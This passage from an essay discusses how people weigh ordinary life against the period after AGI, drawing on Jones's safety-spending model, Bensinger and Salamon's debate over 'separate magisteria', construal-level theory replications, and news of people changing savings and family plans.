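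Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His model treats the population as one selfish person who divides income between consumption and safety. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety in each of the ten years.

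In most of the cases Jones tries, the best share is at least 1%, though it can be zero if the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. These results assume that everyone spends together, because the risk in his model depends on total spending. A person who alone put 15.8% of their income into AI safety would get almost no benefit from it.

It doesn't follow that anyone will press governments to act. Shulman and Thornley write that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", and this applies to politicians too. They think the campaigning should be done by longtermists, who are willing to make sacrifices for other people. They also think longtermists should promise not to push governments beyond what cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own moral commitments support, because otherwise voters may fear that longtermists would sacrifice them to the distant future.

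Shulman and Thornley also describe where the interests of people alive today differ from those of later generations. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that it permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war therefore matters relatively more to people alive today. Refuges, in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization, matter relatively more to later generations, because they would save few of the living but might save the whole later period.

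They expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because both would include the cheapest and most effective measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, if safer laboratories and an early-warning system would each halve the danger from engineered diseases, the second one a government adopts removes half as much risk as the first. This is plausible, but a small difference in risk could still be a huge difference in value for someone who expects trillions of future lives.

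Shulman and Thornley answer that no democracy would keep paying for the strongly longtermist policy, and they would rather persuade citizens to pay for part of the difference. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

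## The objection that the two periods are one world

People who divide their effort between two periods can easily start thinking about them separately, associating school fees and dentists with one and extinction with the other. Bensinger objected to this habit in 2022, and the commenter proposed the two-period sum in reply. Bensinger's objection does not obviously apply to the sum too.

### The meaning of "magisteria"

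In *Nonoverlapping Magisteria*, Gould (1997) took the word "magisterium" from a 1950 papal encyclical, where it meant the Church's authority to teach. He used it for any domain in which a subject has such authority. In his view, science has authority over what the universe is made of and why it works as it does, and religion has authority over moral meaning and value.

The boundary between them rules out certain inferences. In the encyclical, Pius XII rejected the idea that humans have many first parents, because Catholics hold that everyone inherits original sin from Adam. Gould admitted that he didn't understand the theology in detail, but he thought the pope was overstepping if he meant to use a doctrine about sin to settle a factual question about human ancestry.

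The domains "bump right up against each other", Gould wrote, and a question such as what humans owe to other species draws on both. McGrath writes in *A “Consilience of Equal Regard”* that Gould later spoke more often of a "consilience of equal regard" and recognized how porous the divisions between disciplines are.

Bensinger borrowed the idea of a barrier to inference. In the thread under Salamon's post, he explained that he was talking about "which inferences are allowed to propagate or transfer" and whether a subject feels close or remote. This separation has little to do with dates. A person can think about 2026 and 2060 within one magisterium, or keep this week's dental appointment and this week's AI news in separate ones.

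### A long life for one's children

Bensinger complained that half the blog posts he read had lost touch with daily life and the other half ignored the part of his life that would come during and after the invention of AGI. His main example was parents, who want their children to live long, happy lives. He thought that how long and happy those lives will be depends almost entirely on how the transition goes. Preventing an AI catastrophe therefore serves the same goal as driving carefully, and parents have no reason to treat death by AI as any better than death in a car accident.

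Suppose a girl is five, the transition is ten years away, and she would otherwise live to 85. She would lose 80 years of life if she died in a car accident this year, and 70 if an AI killed everyone at the transition. In the two-period sum, 10 of her remaining years belong to the earlier period and 70 to the later one, so both deaths count as enormous losses. The mistake comes from assigning "my children" to Ub and "AI" to Ua, which makes it seem that the family would lose 10 years in the accident and nothing in the AI catastrophe.

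The formula does not require that classification. Each term covers everything of value in its period, and an action can change both. But a parent's goal of a long life for their daughter does limit the weights they can choose. The case against discounting a child's later years applies here too, so if the parent measures both periods in the same unit, a and b should be equal for her life. The parent may still put the earlier period first, as the 2022 commenter wanted to allow, but they need another reason, such as the value they place on the years when the family lives together.

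Bensinger thought that people neglect AI risk partly because they "are more myopic than they wish they were", not only because they lack altruism. Correcting for this myopia changes how much safety is worth to a parent, but not how much it costs. Someone who pays $300 for a car seat that lowers a child's risk of death by one in 10,000 should be willing to pay as much for an equal reduction in the risk from AI, but the comparison with college fees showed that no one can buy that reduction for close to $300.

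### Phase transitions

Zack M. Davis, another reader, thought it was undignified to pretend that life after AGI isn't a different magisterium. He argued that the balance of forces that makes up today's world is unstable and will not last. He read Bensinger's college example as being about delaying the change until the children are old enough to go, not as assuming that people would still go to college afterwards. He found it somewhat dubious that a technologically mature civilization would have "people" in it at all.

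On his reading, a parent might want to delay AI by four years so that a daughter can finish her degree, which adds four years of ordinary life before T, or to make AI safer, which improves the state of the world at T. A parent could want either without the other, and describing them as a single goal can hide the difference.

Bensinger replied that the physical world has phase transitions but no magisteria. Someone planning to cross a frozen lake once it melts in spring will need a boat instead of skates, but they can work this out with the same physics they use in winter.

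Bensinger then separated two reasons why going to college after superintelligence sounds silly. He accepted the first, that the world will be very different and AI will probably abolish or transform institutions like colleges within a short time. The second is that the future feels too fantastic and large in scale to have room for one person's routine or ambitions. He rejected this because the feeling is no evidence about what people's lives will contain.

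He advised pursuing a goal like college in much the same way as the broader goal behind it, while allowing that something else may matter more by then. A parent who wants college for the sake of an interesting and independent life can ask how the transition might affect those things without predicting what will happen to universities. He said the same of romance and having children, which may work in radically different ways after AGI but still depend on AGI going well.

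This answers Davis's point about institutions better than his doubt about people. If the later world has no people, the parent's goal has failed, which is a reason to care about the transition now. But if people in the later world live in ways nobody can picture, broadening the goal helps less, because "an interesting life" is compatible with so many futures that it may not help a parent choose between them.

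### Near and far thinking

Bensinger called the remote, grand kind of thinking "far-mode". The terms "near" and "far" come from the economist Robin Hanson, who took the idea from construal-level theory. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out that theory in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), arguing that people think more abstractly about events that are more distant from them, whether in time, in space, socially or because the events are hypothetical. For example, someone invited to a wedding next year may think about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before they will think about what to wear and how to get there.

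In Overcoming Bias' *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson added that anything near tends to bring other near things to mind, and likewise for far things. LessWrong's *near far thinking* associates the far mode with global events, strangers, confident predictions and polarized evaluations. A remark on Overcoming Bias suggests that people are more selfish in near mode and more concerned with others in far mode. If this is right, people who place superintelligence in the distant future will tend to picture it as either utopia or extinction, and as a matter for humanity rather than for their own family. It would also help explain why people can be very bad at picturing Ua, as the 2022 commenter conceded.

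The evidence for the theory has weakened considerably. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of them. For example, they could describe brushing their teeth as preventing decay or as moving a brush around in their mouth. Those who imagined next year chose, on average, only 0.32 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than those who imagined tomorrow. This was a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

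Neither distance in space nor unlikelihood made a clear difference. Social distance at first seemed to make people think more concretely, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes a separate project that repeated 20 published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate.

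Defenders of the theory replied to Calderon and colleagues in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blamed inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions, and reported that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study both showed an effect of time. The complaint about attention is not very convincing, because excluding the roughly 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check barely changed the results. Some of the other faults may matter more. Time could have a small effect, but not one large enough to explain why somebody treats superintelligence as a separate realm.

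None of these experiments compared ordinary life with life after AGI, so they are only indirect evidence about Bensinger's claim. His argument also doesn't depend on the theory, because a feeling that the future is too grand for dentists is a bad basis for a forecast whatever its cause.

### Putting off a child

Salamon was thinking of her own decision when she told Bensinger that people often feel as though there were several worlds. Around 2016 she badly wanted to try for a child, but she thought she probably shouldn't, because she believed that AI might come soon and that she could help make it safe. She tried every technique she knew to find out whether she agreed at a gut level, and she seemed to prefer waiting until after the singularity, the point at which AI leaves human abilities far behind. She consulted people who understood the psychology, and most of them thought she was all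 right, both then and a few years later.

But after a while she fell into what she called a "bleached out depression". She found it hard to care about anything, and it became easier to look as though she was trying than to really try. She thought this came partly from the decision, though she found the connection very hard to see directly.

Salamon gave three reasons for distrusting plans to pursue love or children "after the Singularity". Many people think they ought to believe in AI safety work, often because those around them do, but don't really expect it to succeed. Even a sincere belief may not reach the part of a person that wants a child, which she called "the animal", and that part may register only that the person is giving up. Giving up so central a goal may also damage a person's ability to care about other things. She worried most about people near the end of their fertile years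 who had picked up the plan from their social circle.

She saw a related loss among effective altruists, some of whom told her that they could no longer enjoy an idle Saturday at the beach with friends. Setting days aside hadn't helped, because they had lost the ability to relax. If this is common, people who suspend part of their life before the transition can't count on being able to resume it afterwards.

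The two-period sum can include such costs. Suppose a researcher can have a child now, worth 10 points to her, and still do work worth 12. If she waits, she can do work worth 20 and has a 40% chance of having a child after the transition, worth 4 in expectation. Waiting is better, by 24 points to 22. But if waiting leaves her so listless that her work loses a quarter of its value, the total for waiting falls to 19, and she should have the child now.

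The loss is hard to foresee. Salamon looked for it more carefully than most people would and missed it. Her account is only one person's, given in hindsight, and she might have become depressed anyway, but it is a good reason not to give up something so important for a small calculated advantage.

Bensinger said that her story moved him towards her view about having children, and he wondered whether he or people he knew were making the same mistake. He suggested that the animal might discount the future more steeply than the philosopher does, or might refuse any trade that meant having no children before 45. Having children for the sake of inner harmony could then be wise, even if it did nothing to reduce AI risk. But he still did not feel that he was giving anything up by not having children himself, and death by AI still felt as real to him as death from a gunshot.

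### People who have changed their plans

Recent news reports describe people who let their expectations about AI change how they live. Gioino reported that Soares went a decade without paying into a pension. *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite* (Pujol, 2026) compares him with Elon Musk, who in January advised people not to worry about retirement. Musk's reason was the opposite one, that AI will bring such abundance that savings won't matter. A pension pays off mainly in futures between extinction and abundance, in which its owner is alive and still needs money. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance and abundance 30% has to justify their pension by the remaining 20%.

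One of the two readers who answered Annapurna drew a different conclusion and was trying to be more careful with money, to get through the worst of a strange period. The other thought that anyone who expects AI to create a permanent underclass has a reason to stay out of it, not to save less. All three let their expectations of AI affect how they handle money, so none of them treats the two periods as separate magisteria.

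Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed people in the technology industry who had gone further. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) reposted his report in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. One researcher, whom Price calls Henry, had made the kind of sacrifice that Salamon warned about. He had sworn off dating to devote himself to AI safety, and he gave a third of his income to nonprofits in the field. He was also planning a shelter against engineered diseases, which he expected to cost less than $10,000, including three years' food.

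不懂经 also repeats a story that some young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have started smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer within a few years. If the story is true, they will regret it if they are still alive and AI has changed the world less than they expected, which is roughly when a pension would also have paid off. They have let a forecast about the later period affect their habits, as Bensinger wanted, but have forgotten how uncertain the forecast is.

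Parents are making the same connection. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder stopped abruptly while walking home from her children's elementary school, after seeing AI insiders warn of human extinction.

These are cases that journalists picked, so they don't show how common such reactions are. In *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), SmarterArticles asks why so little has changed when so many people are worried. It cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

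People may carry on as before only because they can do almost nothing about the risk, so the figures may not be the evidence of separate magisteria that they appear to be. A better test would be to look at decisions that depend on the risk even if people can't influence it, such as whether to lock money away until 2060.

Vladimir Nesov, another reader of Salamon's post, would not want everyone to change their plans. He distinguished individuals from civilization, writing that "people are vessels of value, civilization is its custodian." A person may hold the present way of life sacred and dislike thinking too much about what could disrupt it, but a civilization needs an accurate picture of reality, whatever it contains. Nesov therefore thought it healthy for people to live somewhat fictional lives, if they prefer to, while civilization as a whole stays aware of reality.

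He added that, for now, individuals have to do some of civilization's thinking, and that neglecting this would be very dangerous. His division of roles therefore gives most people less freedom to ignore AI than it first seems to. A parent can ignore AI if enough researchers and officials are dealing with it, but has to pay some attention to the subject to know whether they are.

### What would count against the sum itself

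Two values can be added even if they depend on the same causes, people and goals, so Bensinger's objection applies only to a careless use of the sum. The sum requires a common scale on which a gain in one period can make up for a loss in the other, so someone who kept the two periods in separate magisteria could not write it.

Davis's view would threaten the sum if he extended it from institutions to values. If life after the transition were so alien that nobody could compare a year of it with a year of family life today, nobody could state the ratio of a to b. Coefficient Giving has a similar doubt about comparing its worldviews. Davis does not go that far, since he hopes that something of human value can exist after the transition, and people would need some way to recognize it.

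Bensinger's guess about the animal raises a more serious problem. If nothing in the later period could compensate a person for having no children before 45, no finite weights can represent what they want. They could still decide about children first and then use the sum to divide their remaining time and money.

A parent might also feel that a childhood loses much of its point if the child never grows up. The two periods are then complements, so adding their separate values gives the wrong total. This is the formal problem with lives that cross the date. But Bensinger's claim that a long, happy life is a single goal doesn't commit him to this view, because a parent can want as many good years as possible for their daughter and still count each year separately.

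Salamon disagreed most deeply with weighing the two periods at all. She told Bensinger that she wasn't looking for a balancing point between them, and that calculating trade-offs made sense to her only in a short, well-understood crisis. The sum can still describe which histories are better, but hers is a strong objection to using it to decide whether to have a child. The most important factor in her own case was how waiting affected her ability to care, and neither she nor the people she consulted could see that effect at the time.
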